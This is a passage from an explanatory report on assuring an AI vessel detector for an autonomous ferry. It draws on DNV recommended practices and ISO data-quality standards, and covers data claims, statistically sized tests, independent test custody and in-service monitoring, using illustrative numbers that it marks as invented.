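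Requirements illustrate how the levels differ. At level 1, people work out after the fact what the data should have been like. At level 2, individual projects define their own requirements, and at level 3 the whole organisation shares them. At level 4, the organisation links requirements to their effects on the business, and at level 5 it also measures improvement against a baseline. A camera supplier whose labelling rules exist only in one engineer's e-mails would be near the bottom.

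Assessors interview staff, review documents and assign scores, then compare the result with the level the organisation needs, which may be lower than 5. The score is only indirect evidence about any one dataset, and a careful firm of two people might score badly. But the assessment can reveal risks that checking the current data would miss. One of Sandelien's examples is the permanent loss of years of plant data during a software upgrade.

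The third part of RP-0497 suggests a risk analysis. A team scores the risk of each data problem, compares the score with the risk it will tolerate, and decides which problems to deal with first. Remedies can be preventive, such as a second person who checks the labels, or reactive, such as a lookout who notices what the detector has missed.

Myklebust and colleagues reproduce a table from outside DNV that illustrates this kind of ranking. It comes from the Data Safety Initiative, a working group on data in safety-related systems, and combines severity and likelihood into a level from 0 to 4. Higher levels call for more extensive safeguards.

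| Severity | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the ferry's supplier often labels sailing boats as motorboats. The likelihood is high but the severity is minor, because the ferry has to stop for both, so the level is 1. Unlabelled motorboats might have medium likelihood and catastrophic severity, which puts them at level 4. An owner who tolerates level 1 would leave the first problem alone and spend the money on the second. The ranking depends on the supplier's judgement, though, and a supplier in a hurry could rate missing labels as unlikely without checking for them.

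### The 2017 and 2023 editions

The 2023 title replaces "assessment" with "assurance" and "management", which suggests more emphasis on continuing management and less on a single assessment. However, the main parts of the scope statement are still measuring the data, assessing the organisation and ranking the risks. The 2017 statement refers to an organisation's "maturity" and the 2023 statement to its "capabilities", but this may be mostly a change of wording, since DNV still offers a maturity assessment under the new edition.

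In a more substantial change, DNV omitted from the 2023 scope statement a passage linking data quality to information security. The 2017 statement had placed data quality within corporate governance and called for risk assessments that covered data quality and information security together, on the grounds that an intruder could corrupt data and that poorly defined data processes could weaken security.

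In Oil IT's *DNV GL and the Veracity data platform*, an interview in an oil-industry trade journal, a DNV GL representative listed security, big data and data ownership among the new subjects of the 2017 release. Oil IT's *DNV GL’s Data Quality Assessment Framework*, a review of the 2017 edition, observed that some readers might see the analysis of operational risk as "scope creep", and that the link with information security made the field extremely broad. The reviewer's deeper objection was that high-level scores could create a false sense of security. In navigation data, for example, the problems are likely to be "down inside the data", where only someone who knows the subject well may be able to find them.

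The 2023 edition seems to at least partly address the complaint about security, since its scope statement no longer combines the two subjects. Some overlap is unavoidable, because anyone who can alter the ferry's labels can damage its detector. DNV was right to keep the analysis of operational risk, because without considering consequences the supplier can't tell a harmless labelling error from one that could sink a boat.

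According to their scope statements, neither edition explains in detail how to check data quality in each context. That is reasonable for a document that covers power grids as well as ships, but someone who knows the harbour still has to write the checks for the ferry's images.

### What RP-0317 asks about a sensor system

DNV's *Assurance of data collection and transmission in sensor systems* (October 2023, 47 pages) replaced its *Assurance of sensor systems* (2021, 51 pages). The scope is nearly unchanged, except that the new edition refers to an "infrastructure" where the old one referred to a sensor system. DNV describes a sensor system as everything from the origin of the data to the platform where somebody uses them. On the ferry, this would include the camera, its mount, the cables, the clock and the link to the detector's computer.

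RP-0317 calls for two assessments. The technical assessment covers the system's requirements, how it handles failures and how good its data must be. The other covers the organisations that design, install, maintain or operate the system. DNV requires both because a well-designed system will not keep producing good data if nobody looks after it. The method does not cover harm that the sensor system might do to the object it monitors.

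Failure handling matters a great deal for a camera. The crew will probably notice if the ferry's camera goes black, but if it freezes on a picture of an empty harbour, the detector will keep reporting that the harbour is empty.

Timeliness is another quality factor DNV lists, along with accuracy, reliability, completeness and security. Suppose that images reach the detector 2 seconds late. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a vessel that the detector sees at 300 metres is actually 280 metres away, which leaves the ferry 28 seconds instead of the 30 it needs. A supplier that tested its detector on stored images would miss this delay, so the owner needs a functional test on the ferry itself. DNV also recommends calibration, failure mode analysis and third-party audits, although it presents the practice mainly to the energy industry.

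### Independent Quality Monitoring

DNV has built a tool that automates some checks on sensor data. DNV's *Independent Quality Monitoring* (IQM) has a public demonstrator that uses readings from eight sensors, all measuring the temperature of exhaust gas. Karl John Pedersen (2024), in *Digital trust for physical and digital assets*, presented the tool with three numbered rules:

- An outlier is a reading far from the values around it. The demonstrator looks for changes faster than is physically possible. DNV advises the user to investigate what caused the peak and remove the data.
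- Noise is rapid, meaningless variation. It appears in the sample data when the load is low, and the remedy is a filter or a better sensor.
- Drift is a gradual departure from the correct value. The demonstrator infers it from differences between the sensors that vary as the load increases. The user should calibrate or replace the sensors.

The tool also checks for missing, late, frozen and duplicated readings. It judges accuracy by comparing the sensors with each other. In DNV's sample file, three sensors that are supposed to measure the same thing read 286, 310 and 318 at the same moment. At least one must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also can't detect an error that all the sensors share, such as eight sensors all reading 20 degrees too high.

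DNV had already tried this approach on a ship's hull. *Do you trust your data* describes the pilot, in which DNV wrote requirements for the data and converted them into rules for deciding whether the sensor readings were fit for use. Automatic rules suit such data well because a hull sensor may produce thousands of readings a day, and physics limits how fast they can change. DNV says IQM results can also support certificates and compliance statements. Data can pass all the rules a certificate covers and still be wrong, so a buyer should ask which rules those are.

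### Where the framework fits images

The demonstrator follows ISO's *Data quality* (2024), or ISO 8000-210, which covers streams of single digital values and excludes images and video. Its companion on measurement, ISO's *Data quality* (2025), has the same exclusion. The rules therefore suit the ferry's position sensor or a visibility meter, but not its photographs. The supplier could partly apply them to photographs by reducing each image to a number, such as its average sharpness. A dirty lens would then appear as drift and a frozen camera as an unchanging value, but measuring sharpness would not reveal boats that had not been labelled.

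ISO 8000-8 is more useful here because it applies to any type of data. It defines semantic quality through six criteria and illustrates each with an error in an employee register. All six have a counterpart in the ferry's labels.

| Criterion | Error in the employee register | Similar error in the ferry's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | An employee is missing | A boat has no label |
| Consistent | One employee has two numbers | One boat has two conflicting labels |
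| Meaningful | A number belongs to nobody | A label marks a patch of glare |
| Unambiguous | Two employees share a number | One box surrounds two boats |
| Correct entity | Two employees' numbers are mixed up | Two boats swap identities as they cross |
| Correct properties | An address is wrong | A 4-metre boat has a recorded length of 6 metres |

The analogy is limited because a company can usually find out exactly who works for it, but nobody has a complete list of the boats that passed the ferry. A dataset can meet all six criteria and still contain only images from summer mornings, because the criteria cover only the images the supplier has. They also do not address whether the test images are too similar to the training images. Under RP-0497, the supplier would have to write its own criteria for these concerns.

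### Four claims about the ferry's images

The ferry's owner could ask the supplier to support four claims about the data. These claims apply DNV's approach to this example but are not DNV's wording. AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, has its own data requirements. Each claim needs evidence and an active search for defeaters, which are reasons why that evidence might mislead. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides generic templates for defeaters and a template for a machine-learning sensor. All the numbers below are invented.

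**Coverage.** *The training and test images each include enough encounters in every combination of light, visibility, sea state and vessel type for which the owner relies on the detector.*

The best evidence is a table that counts encounters in each combination of conditions, alongside a year of traffic records from the harbour. Separate totals for each condition can mislead. Suppose the supplier has 500 encounters, of which 100 took place in low sun and 100 involved boats shorter than 8 metres. If the two conditions were unrelated, about 20 encounters would combine them, but if small boats mostly go out around midday, there may be none. The data would then include no examples of a small boat against a low sun, which is probably one of the hardest cases for the detector. How many encounters a test needs in each combination is a statistical question about performance.

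**Label accuracy.** *In the test images, at most one in a thousand vessels longer than 5 metres has a missing or incorrect label.*

The limit on labelling errors has to be well below the 1% miss rate in the owner's main claim, or those errors could hide the detector's errors. To provide evidence that the labels meet this limit, a second team could label a random sample without seeing the first team's work. High agreement would suggest that the labels are accurate, although both teams may miss the same faint boat.

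Missing labels can make a detector's miss rate look much lower than it is. Suppose the labellers overlook the vessel in 20 of 1,000 test encounters, and the detector misses those vessels too. It also misses 9 of the 980 labelled vessels. The supplier will report a miss rate of 9/980, or 0.9%, which appears to meet the 1% limit. The true rate is 29/1,000, or 2.9%.

The owner therefore needs a source of information other than the photographs. ISO 8000-8 recommends considering "trusted surrogates", such as an electronic record that somebody has already verified. For ships, an obvious candidate is the Automatic Identification System, through which larger vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio. However, many small boats don't carry it, and labellers are most likely to miss these boats. Radar or an observer on the quay would help detect them.

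**Separation.** *No voyage contributes images to both the training set and the test set.*

This claim guards against a detector that does well in testing because it was trained on nearly identical pictures. In the 70 seconds before a vessel reaches the 300-metre line, a camera that saves two images a second takes 140 nearly identical pictures of it. If the supplier randomly puts 80% of all images in the training set, the chance that all 140 end up there is 0.8^140, or about 3 in 100 trillion, so practically every vessel would appear in both the training and test sets.

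Lists of the voyages in the training and test sets are simple evidence, and a program can confirm that they do not overlap. But if the ferry crosses every 20 minutes, two separate voyages can show the same anchored yacht in the same light. Even with correct lists, the detector could then be tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on. Splitting the images by day, or preferably by week, would be safer. The harbour's pilot boat may still appear in both sets, so the supplier should also report results for vessels that are absent from the training set.

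**Traceability.** *For every image, the supplier can show when, where and with which camera it was taken, who labelled it under which instructions, what has changed since, and which versions of the detector used it.*

Without such records, a supplier that discovers a bad labelling instruction cannot tell which images it affected or which detectors were trained on them. An auditor can test the claim by tracing randomly chosen images back to their original recordings, and by asking the supplier to rebuild the exact dataset behind a given version of the detector. Checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, help show that a file has not changed since the code was made.

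A complete record can still contain errors from the start. The companies that Myklebust and colleagues interviewed reported clocks that were off by several seconds, and problems with summer time. If the ferry's camera clock is 5 seconds off and the supplier uses radar records to calculate distances, a vessel closing at 10 metres per second will be 50 metres from its recorded position. An image labelled "300 metres" might show a boat at 250. The checksum would still match, because the wrong time was already in the file when the camera recorded it.

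## Claims about model performance

A test of the ferry's detector needs good images, and the supplier must also show that the detector performs well on them. DNV's practices on data-driven models (RP-0510) and machine-learning applications (RP-0665) help to organise this work, but the number of vessels a test needs has to be worked out statistically.

### What RP-0510 assesses

DNV describes RP-0510 as a way to assess the development process, the model and the risks of its intended use. Any one of these can have problems even when the other two look fine. Suppose the ferry's supplier trained 40 versions of the detector and kept the one with the best score on the test images. That score may be due to luck, and only someone who examined the development process would know. The assessment of intended use should show whether even a good detector is too risky to use without a lookout.

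DNV also says the assessment makes a successful project more likely. A project can succeed commercially and still produce a detector that is not good enough for a particular ferry, so an owner who sees a favourable assessment should ask which risks it covered.

Murray, Rødseth and colleagues wrote in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (2022) that DNV's guidance on data-driven models, presumably RP-0510, "lacks the bridge to approval" of AI on autonomous ships. An authority could read a thorough assessment of a detector and still have no rule for deciding whether to accept it.

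DNV may have revised RP-0510. In a December 2024 report, Markussen and colleagues at DNV listed it under a different title, *Assurance of data driven applications*, which matches the wording of the update DNV had announced. This makes a revision more likely than the unchanged download page suggests, although they may have used a title that DNV was still planning.

### How RP-0665 organises the work up to release

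According to the scope statement on GlobalSpec, RP-0665 sets out processes for ensuring that a machine-learning application is trustworthy throughout its life cycle, with recommendations and requirements "on several levels". The fullest public outline of the practice is DNV's *AI training course*, a two-day introduction that teaches participants to determine an application's complexity level, deal with high-risk applications, and work out which requirements apply to their own case.

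The table groups the subjects in the outline. The questions in the last column are illustrations for the ferry and are not DNV's wording.

| Level | Subjects in the outline | A question for the ferry's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Maturity, data management, risk management, decision management | Who may approve a detector for release? |
| Project | Planning, control, information management, quality management | Did the team fix the pass mark before the test? |
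| Life cycle | Processes from defining the problem to updating the application | Which tests must a version pass before release? |
| Application | Performance, robustness, transparency, security, privacy, fairness, human oversight | Does spray on the lens make the detector miss more boats? |

The outline does not define the complexity levels. They probably determine how much work a team has to do, since participants learn which requirements apply to them. This would match DNV's general position. *Towards trustworthy industrial AI systems*, Irvine's summary of an earlier DNV position paper, compares AI to a human expert, whose recommendations people examine more rigorously when more depends on them.

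"High-risk" is harder to interpret because the course also covers the EU's AI Act, which has its own high-risk category. Systems in that category must undergo a conformity assessment before sale. DNV's category may or may not have the same boundaries, so a ferry owner should check the detector against DNV's category and the Act's separately.

The two practices differ mainly in what they cover. RP-0510 focuses on a project and the model it produces, while RP-0665 adds requirements on the organisation behind the project and on features such as security and human oversight. RP-0665 also covers the period after release, when monitoring becomes important. RP-0510 applies to more kinds of model and would also suit a simple statistical model of the ferry's fuel use, but RP-0665 is the more natural choice for the detector.

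### Numerical thresholds

DNV's public descriptions of the two practices give no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of test images. DNV says RP-0665 is meant to keep applications aligned with their intended purposes and within acceptable risk. The purpose and the acceptable risk depend on the use, so the supplier most likely has to take the thresholds from the ferry's requirements.

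Bureau Veritas, another classification society, has openly published its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Under these guidelines, the provider of a model chooses the metrics, sets an acceptable score for each, and justifies both. The deployer then validates the whole system under real conditions and sets limits for its operation. Bureau Veritas can reject those limits, and gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of a limit it might find insufficient.

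The guidelines include a sample report on a detector that finds vessels and obstacles in images. The detector must have an accuracy of at least 0.90 (90% of its predictions correct), and it scores 0.905 on the test images. When testers deliberately disturb the images, its accuracy must be at least 0.85. It averages 0.88, but its lowest result is 0.83.

These figures are only examples, but they show why the choice of metric matters. The average under disturbance passes even though the worst result is below the limit. Accuracy can also mislead when there is little traffic. If 95% of a camera's images show empty water, a detector that never reports anything is right on 95% of them.

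### Scoring an encounter

To test the claim that at most 1% of vessels are still unreported at 300 metres, the ferry's supplier needs a rule for classifying each encounter as either reported in time or missed.

The rule has to cover cases where the detector might draw a box around the boat for a single frame at 800 metres and then lose it, or report a patch of glare beside a boat it has missed. The supplier could count a report only if its direction is within 3 degrees of the vessel's true direction and it lasts without interruption for the final two seconds before the vessel reaches 300 metres (the angle and duration are invented). Radar or another independent source would have to provide the true direction and distance.

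The supplier should write down the rule for what counts as a detection before the test. Otherwise, someone could decide afterwards that a single frame at 800 metres was enough.

Markussen and colleagues also point out that some AI systems give different results when someone repeats a test with the same input. A detector with fixed parameters should usually be consistent, but a busy computer may skip different frames on each run. The supplier could run every recording five times and count the vessel as missed if the detector misses it in any run. The five runs would still count as one encounter, since they add no new vessels.

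### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real vessels that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that correspond to real vessels. If TP is the number of vessels correctly reported, FN the number missed and FP the number of false reports, then

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP).

The ferry's claim is a miss rate of at most 1%, counted over encounters, which is the same as a recall of at least 99%.

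Precision is less useful to the crew than the number of false alarms per hour, because precision depends on traffic. Suppose that in 100 hours of summer service the detector reports 396 of 400 vessels and raises 200 false alarms. Its precision is 396/596, or 66%. In 100 hours of winter service it reports all 40 vessels and again raises 200 false alarms, so its precision falls to 40/240, or 17%. In both seasons the crew get two false alarms per hour. The owner can better judge from this rate whether the crew will keep paying attention, and it should have its own limit.

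Counting by image can make false alarms look rarer than they are. In *VerifAI*, a study by the research organisation Fraunhofer for Germany's maritime agency, Koch, Stach and colleagues give the example of an imaginary ship camera that must recognise 95% of ships and mistake at most 5% of non-ships for ships. The camera takes 15 images a second, or 54,000 an hour. If the 5% applied to images of empty sea, the detector could report a ship in 2,700 images an hour. The crew might experience these as a single three-minute alarm caused by glare or as hundreds of separate alarms.

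Computer-vision researchers often summarise a detector's performance with average precision. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and its user sets the minimum score for a detection to count. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more vessels but usually raises more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it covers all possible thresholds, but the ferry will use only one.

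More seriously, researchers normally calculate average precision over frames, which ignores how the misses are distributed among vessels. Over 100 encounters of 600 frames each, one detector might miss every tenth frame of every vessel, while a second misses all the frames of ten vessels and none of the others. Both have a recall of 90% over frames, and their average precision could be identical. With a scoring rule that tolerates gaps of a single frame, the first detector reports every vessel in time, but the second misses one vessel in ten, which is ten times the limit. Average precision also ignores whether a detector reported a vessel at 400 metres or at 200.

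The measure is still useful to engineers who want to compare two versions of a detector quickly, but the owner needs a count of encounters.

### The number of encounters

The simplest test allows no misses. If a detector misses a share p of vessels, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The owner wants this chance to be at most 5% for any detector that misses more than 1%, so

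0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(0.99) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

The supplier therefore needs 299 encounters without a miss. Engineers would describe this result as 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 1%, meaning that a detector with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. A detector that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the detectors entering the test usually are.

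A test without misses is cheap but harsh. A detector that really misses 0.5% of vessels, half of what the claim allows, gets through 299 encounters only 22% of the time. The supplier can give a good detector a better chance by allowing some misses and testing more encounters. With three misses allowed, it needs 773. (A common approximation gives about 775.)

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
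|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

Even with three misses allowed, a detector with half the permitted miss rate fails the test more than half the time. A supplier that wants a good chance of passing needs a much better detector than the claim requires, or a much longer test.

The supplier has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans for no misses, gets one in the first 299 encounters, and then continues to 473 to try to meet the next row's condition. This gives a detector that misses just over 1% of vessels a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 5% to 7.6%.

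A similar calculation for false alarms uses hours of testing. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, the number of hours without one needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the permitted hourly rate. To support a limit of one false alarm per ten hours on average, the supplier needs about 30 hours without one.

### Separate conditions

A single miss rate for all conditions can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose that 2% of the ferry's encounters involve a small boat against a low sun, and the detector misses 40% of those boats but no others. Its overall miss rate is 0.8%, so it satisfies the claim.

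The owner could require the detector to meet the limit in each combination of conditions. Three kinds of daylight, two ranges of visibility and two sizes of vessel make twelve combinations. With 299 encounters in each, the total is 12 × 299 = 3,588 encounters.

If the ferry meets ten vessels a day, 299 encounters would take about a month and 3,588 about a year. The test would actually take longer, because the combinations are not equally common. At this rate, a small boat against a low sun appears only once every five days, so 299 such encounters would take about four years.

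A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% would also probably fail if it had to complete all twelve tests without a miss. It would pass each test 74% of the time but have less than a 3% chance of passing all twelve. Allowing up to three misses per test raises that chance to about 91%, but requires 773 encounters per test, or 9,276 in total.

One option is to accept a weaker claim for the rare combinations. To support a miss rate of at most 5%, the supplier needs only 59 encounters without a miss. Another option is to stop relying on the detector in those conditions. Murray and colleagues expect approval to become easier if designers restrict the situations the automation handles and pass the others to a human operator. For example, posting an extra lookout on the ferry when the sun is low might well cost less than four years of testing. Simulated encounters could fill some of the gaps if the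 supplier can show that they resemble real ones.

### Why frames are poor substitutes for encounters

Frames of the same boat are alike, so each additional frame adds little information. Suppliers may still prefer to count frames, since a camera produces so many.

To see how little, record each frame as 1 if the detector misses the vessel and 0 if it does not. Let σ² be the variance of these results and ρ the correlation between any two frames from the same encounter, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. The average over m frames then has the variance

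σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

The average over k independent frames would have the variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of frames:

k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A camera running at 15 frames a second takes 600 frames in the 40 seconds before a vessel reaches the 300-metre line. If ρ is 0.5, then k = 600/300.5, so the 600 frames are equivalent to about two independent ones. A faster camera would hardly help, because k can never exceed 1/ρ. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the 600 frames would be equivalent to about ten independent ones. The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of frames, although neighbouring frames are usually more alike than those further apart.

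Those two effective frames still show only one boat. For the ferry's claim, the encounter remains a single trial.

Treating frames as if they were independent encounters can greatly overstate a model's reliability. Suppose a supplier reports 6,000 frames without a miss, all from ten encounters. If it treated the frames as independent, it would claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.05%. With ten encounters and no missed vessels, the correct limit is about 26%.

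Koch and colleagues' study contains a table of invented test results in which a detector finds the ship in 980 cases and misses it in 4. This miss rate of 0.4% is well within the ferry's limit. But if each case is one image, and the camera saves 140 images during an approach, as the ferry's does, the 984 cases could represent only seven vessels.

Encounters can be correlated too. Boats that pass on the same hazy afternoon are all seen through haze, and the same pilot boat may pass several times in a day. With ten encounters a day and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the formula shows that each day's encounters provide as much information as about 5.3 independent ones. The supplier would then need roughly 570 encounters to obtain as much information as 299 independent ones would provide. Murray and colleagues list this problem among the challenges for AI on ships, noting that standard methods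 assume independent data and that real applications do not satisfy this assumption.

### Who should hold the test data

A supplier that runs its own test has a conflict of interest. Even an honest supplier can fit its detector to the test images by trying many versions and keeping whichever scores best. Murray and colleagues mention the same danger for training and validation images. Even with 299 new encounters for each version, if a supplier tests 20 versions that each miss slightly more than 1% of vessels, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The owner should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tested.

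Koch and colleagues propose that the auditor obtain the test data. In their procedure, the manufacturer first defines the operating conditions, metrics and success criteria, which the auditor then reviews. If a standard already exists for a similar component, the manufacturer's criteria must be at least as strict. The manufacturer also describes its development data, including the ship types, weather and light in the images and how often each occurs.

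The auditor checks that this description covers the same variables as the operating conditions, and halts the procedure if it does not. The auditor then collects or generates images that the manufacturer did not use in development. If the manufacturer trained its detector on a public collection, the auditor cannot use that collection. Before the test, the auditor shows the manufacturer sample data, and the manufacturer can point out differences from what it expected and correct its description. Finally, the auditor runs the detector without examining how it works, compares the results with the success criteria, and checks that the detector stays inactive outside its operating conditions.

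This arrangement has an advantage over a test the supplier runs alone, because the supplier cannot train its detector on images it has never had. The discussion of sample data also prevents pointless failures, such as those caused by testing with the wrong type of camera.

This approach is weak because the auditor looks for data that match the manufacturer's description. If the ferry's supplier has never thought about low sun, its operating conditions and data description may both omit it, and the auditor's consistency check will then find nothing wrong. The ferry's owner could reduce this risk by giving the auditor a year of traffic and weather records from the harbour. The auditor should also keep the sample separate from the final test images, or the supplier could tune its detector to the test images.

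Koch and colleagues assume that a test set combining real images with generated ones, including altered copies of the real images, works better than a set with only real or only artificial images. They cite research which found that expanding a set this way improves training, but that is weak support for doing the same in a test. A mirrored photograph of a yacht may help a detector learn, but it shows the same yacht and adds almost nothing to the number of independent encounters.

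The proposal has some official backing, since two members of the maritime agency's staff co-wrote *VerifAI*, a journal article by Stach, Koch and colleagues on the same framework. The study by Koch and colleagues is still a recommendation to the agency, and its figures of 95% and 5% come from the data sheet of an imaginary product. They advise the agency to develop international standards for metrics and success criteria with other test institutions.

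For the ferry, the classification society or an independent laboratory could hold the images. Whichever holds them should tell the supplier whether the detector passed and how many vessels it missed, but should not hand over the images. If the supplier trained a new version on the missed vessels, those images could no longer show how the detector would perform on vessels it has never seen.

### What a passed test leaves unsupported

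If the ferry's detector passes with no misses in 299 independent encounters, the owner has good evidence about that version of the detector in the mix of conditions tested. But the result is weak evidence about rare situations that the claim covers. For example, a type of boat that makes up one in a thousand encounters has about a 74% chance of not appearing in the test.

Murray and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of test cases can fully establish how a learned model will perform in operation, because its behaviour depends heavily on its training data. They consider it infeasible to guarantee performance in every situation, and prefer a system that can detect its own limits and alert an operator in time. This is attractive for the ferry, but the system's ability to detect its limits would also need testing, because a detector that misses a boat may report empty water with as much confidence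 as when the water really is empty.

The test also doesn't cover what happens after the report. A crew member may not notice the alarm, or the ferry may take longer than 30 seconds to stop on a wet day with a full load. A pass for this version also doesn't apply to a retrained one. RP-0665's requirements on organisation and decisions can give the owner some grounds for expecting the supplier to test the next version as carefully. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), introduced a method that likewise places model verification within a wider safety argument.

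A 1% miss rate may be unacceptable even if the system passes its test. With ten encounters a day, about 36 vessels a year would still reach the 300-metre line unreported.

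## Monitoring in operation and changes to the model

Once the ferry is in service, the owner has to notice when operating conditions no longer match those under which the detector was tested. When the supplier delivers a new version, the owner has to know which parts of the argument to redo.

### What DNV asks for after release

According to the scope statement on GlobalSpec, RP-0671 covers how to show compliance with a system's requirements throughout its lifecycle. Hafver gives retraining as an example of the frequent updates this is meant to handle. When DNV launched the practice in 2023, it said assurance should happen continuously, or at least as often as the system changes.

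DNV's *AssuranceOps* says that each time a team returns to the assurance argument, it should ask whether the evidence for each claim is still valid after the latest change to the data or model, which changes require new verification, and what evidence it can reuse. DNV is concerned that teams often write assurance cases late and update them by hand, so the documents gradually stop describing the system in use.

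The claims determine what is worth monitoring, because monitoring provides evidence for them. The ferry's claim is about vessels still unreported at 300 metres, so the owner should log the distance at which the detector first reports each vessel. The lifecycle perspective in Operations Engineer's summary is meant to protect stakeholders' interests for as long as the system exists. A new kayak club beside the quay would change who is affected, and would therefore be a reason to review the argument even if the detector's performance had not changed.

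RP-0665 covers how a supplier produces the next version of a model. DNV's course on the practice includes requirements for life-cycle processes, and DNV describes the life cycle as running from problem definition to deployment and update, often several times over. The requirements for decision and quality management presumably apply to a retrained detector as well as the original.

DNV's public descriptions of the two practices give no monitoring interval, alarm limit or list of tests to repeat after retraining. The owner and supplier should agree on these before release, because an owner with a full timetable will be tempted to dismiss an alarm that would disrupt it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which is separate from RP-0671 despite the similar title, likewise has the team write down in advance when and how it will carry out each activity.

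*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, divides continuous assurance into calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge and event-triggered reassessment, so that nobody has to rerun every test all the time. The ferry's owner could review the argument each autumn, count missed vessels every day, hire a boat twice a year to approach the ferry, and reassess the affected claims whenever somebody replaces the camera. The division is sensible, but the intervals in *R-BED* are illustrative defaults with no empirical basis.

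### Whether a data point can invalidate a certificate

In its 2023 announcement, DNV wrote that a conventional certificate for an AI-enabled system "could be invalidated with each collected data point".

If a detector keeps learning in service, each new image can change its parameters, and the test result then applies to a version that no longer exists. Most single images would change it very little, but only another test could confirm that, and tests are slow. Suppose the owner runs the same detector on five ferries, each of which meets ten vessels a day. (These and all later numbers for the ferries are invented.) If a test requires 299 vessels, the ferries need six days to meet them. A detector that updated itself every night would change five times before the test was complete.

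A frozen model's parameters stay fixed after release, so new data can change what the owner knows about the detector but not the detector itself. Suppose the detector passed its test with no misses in 299 encounters, which supports a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If it then misses the next vessel, the record becomes one miss in 300, which supports a limit of only about 1.6% at the same confidence. Withdrawing the certificate would be an overreaction, since even a detector that satisfies the claim may miss one vessel in a hundred, so the owner needs a rule for how many misses are too many.

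The surroundings, sensors and use of a frozen model still change, for example when a new timetable makes the ferry go faster. Markussen and colleagues list changes to equipment, staff skills and operating procedures among the causes of what they call model deterioration, although none of these alters the model. Such changes can undermine a certificate whether or not anybody collects data.

DNV's conclusion that fixed-term certificates suit such systems poorly is therefore sounder than the reason it gave. A more useful certificate would specify the detector version, the operating conditions and the events that end the certificate's validity.

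Some assessors are moving in this direction. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes CABCA, a framework in which the measurements from regular assessment cycles also support the formal declaration of conformity. Named owners of each system are responsible for decisions about reducing its risks. Regular measurement ties a certificate to recent evidence, but the certificate won't cover small boats if the measurements omit them.

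### Learning while in service

Murray and colleagues, from the research institute SINTEF and the equipment maker Kongsberg Seatex, wrote in 2022 that giving safety-certified autonomous vehicles the ability to learn was "not realistic". They describe approval as verifying that a system can handle the relevant situations when it enters service. If the system later changes its own behaviour, somebody would have to prove that the change creates no new and possibly unknown risks.

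They acknowledge that some authors call a system fully autonomous only if it learns while acting. They accept AI in components such as the ferry's detector if someone can verify that it works for its intended use.

Later publications are more permissive. In 2024, Markussen and colleagues at DNV suggested adaptive learning, in which a model adjusts continuously to new information, as one way to counteract deterioration. They were writing about the petroleum industry, where independent barriers are supposed to catch control software errors, and they did not expect AI to be used in dedicated safety functions in the near future.

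Bureau Veritas's 2025 guidelines come closer to the ferry's case because they allow continuous learning if a qualified expert continuously supervises, interprets and documents it. But they also call for every update to go through each stage of the life cycle, including data checks and model evaluation. A detector that learned every night would therefore need a new evaluation after each night's update. In practice this is frequent retraining, so the difference from the 2022 position is smaller than it looks.

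Another problem with letting the ferry's detector learn in service is that nobody has labelled the new images. If the detector used its own reports as labels, every boat it missed would count as empty water, and further training could make it miss such boats more consistently. Markussen and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback loop, in which a model's output affects its later input. The supplier can avoid it by collecting images on the ferries, labelling them ashore and releasing a tested version a few times a year. The delay does little harm, because the boats in a harbour do not change much from day to day.

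### What the owner can monitor

The owner can monitor the detector's input images, its reports, how well those reports agree with another source, and accidents or near misses.

Problems with the images show up fastest. Within minutes, a program can detect a frozen camera or a blurred picture, much as DNV's Independent Quality Monitoring does for numerical sensor data. It can also compare today's images with the training images to find conditions that are new to the detector, but this comparison cannot show whether the detector has become worse. Every image is darker in November, but the detector may work just as well. A new type of boat fills so few pixels that it hardly changes any average, even if the detector misses it.

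The detector's reports are almost as quick to check. The owner can track how many vessels it reports per hour, how steadily it follows them and its confidence scores. Murray and colleagues describe Monte Carlo dropout, which processes the same image several times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. If the results vary widely, the model is uncertain and the system can alert an operator. It is harder to interpret a drop in reports, or none at all, because the detector may be missing boats or rain may have kept them in harbour.

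An owner who checks only average scores can also miss important events. Bureau Veritas's guidelines include an illustrative log for an hour of heavy rain. The error rate peaks at 0.07, below the limit of 0.08, and confidence never falls below 81%, above the minimum of 80%. But radar noise still causes a false collision warning that lasts 30 seconds and leads to a switch to manual control.

Comparing the detector with another source, such as radar or the position transmitters that larger vessels carry, tests the safety claim directly. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measure tied to a safety claim in this way. The comparison reveals a single miss within minutes, but a change in the miss rate takes days or weeks to detect because misses are rare.

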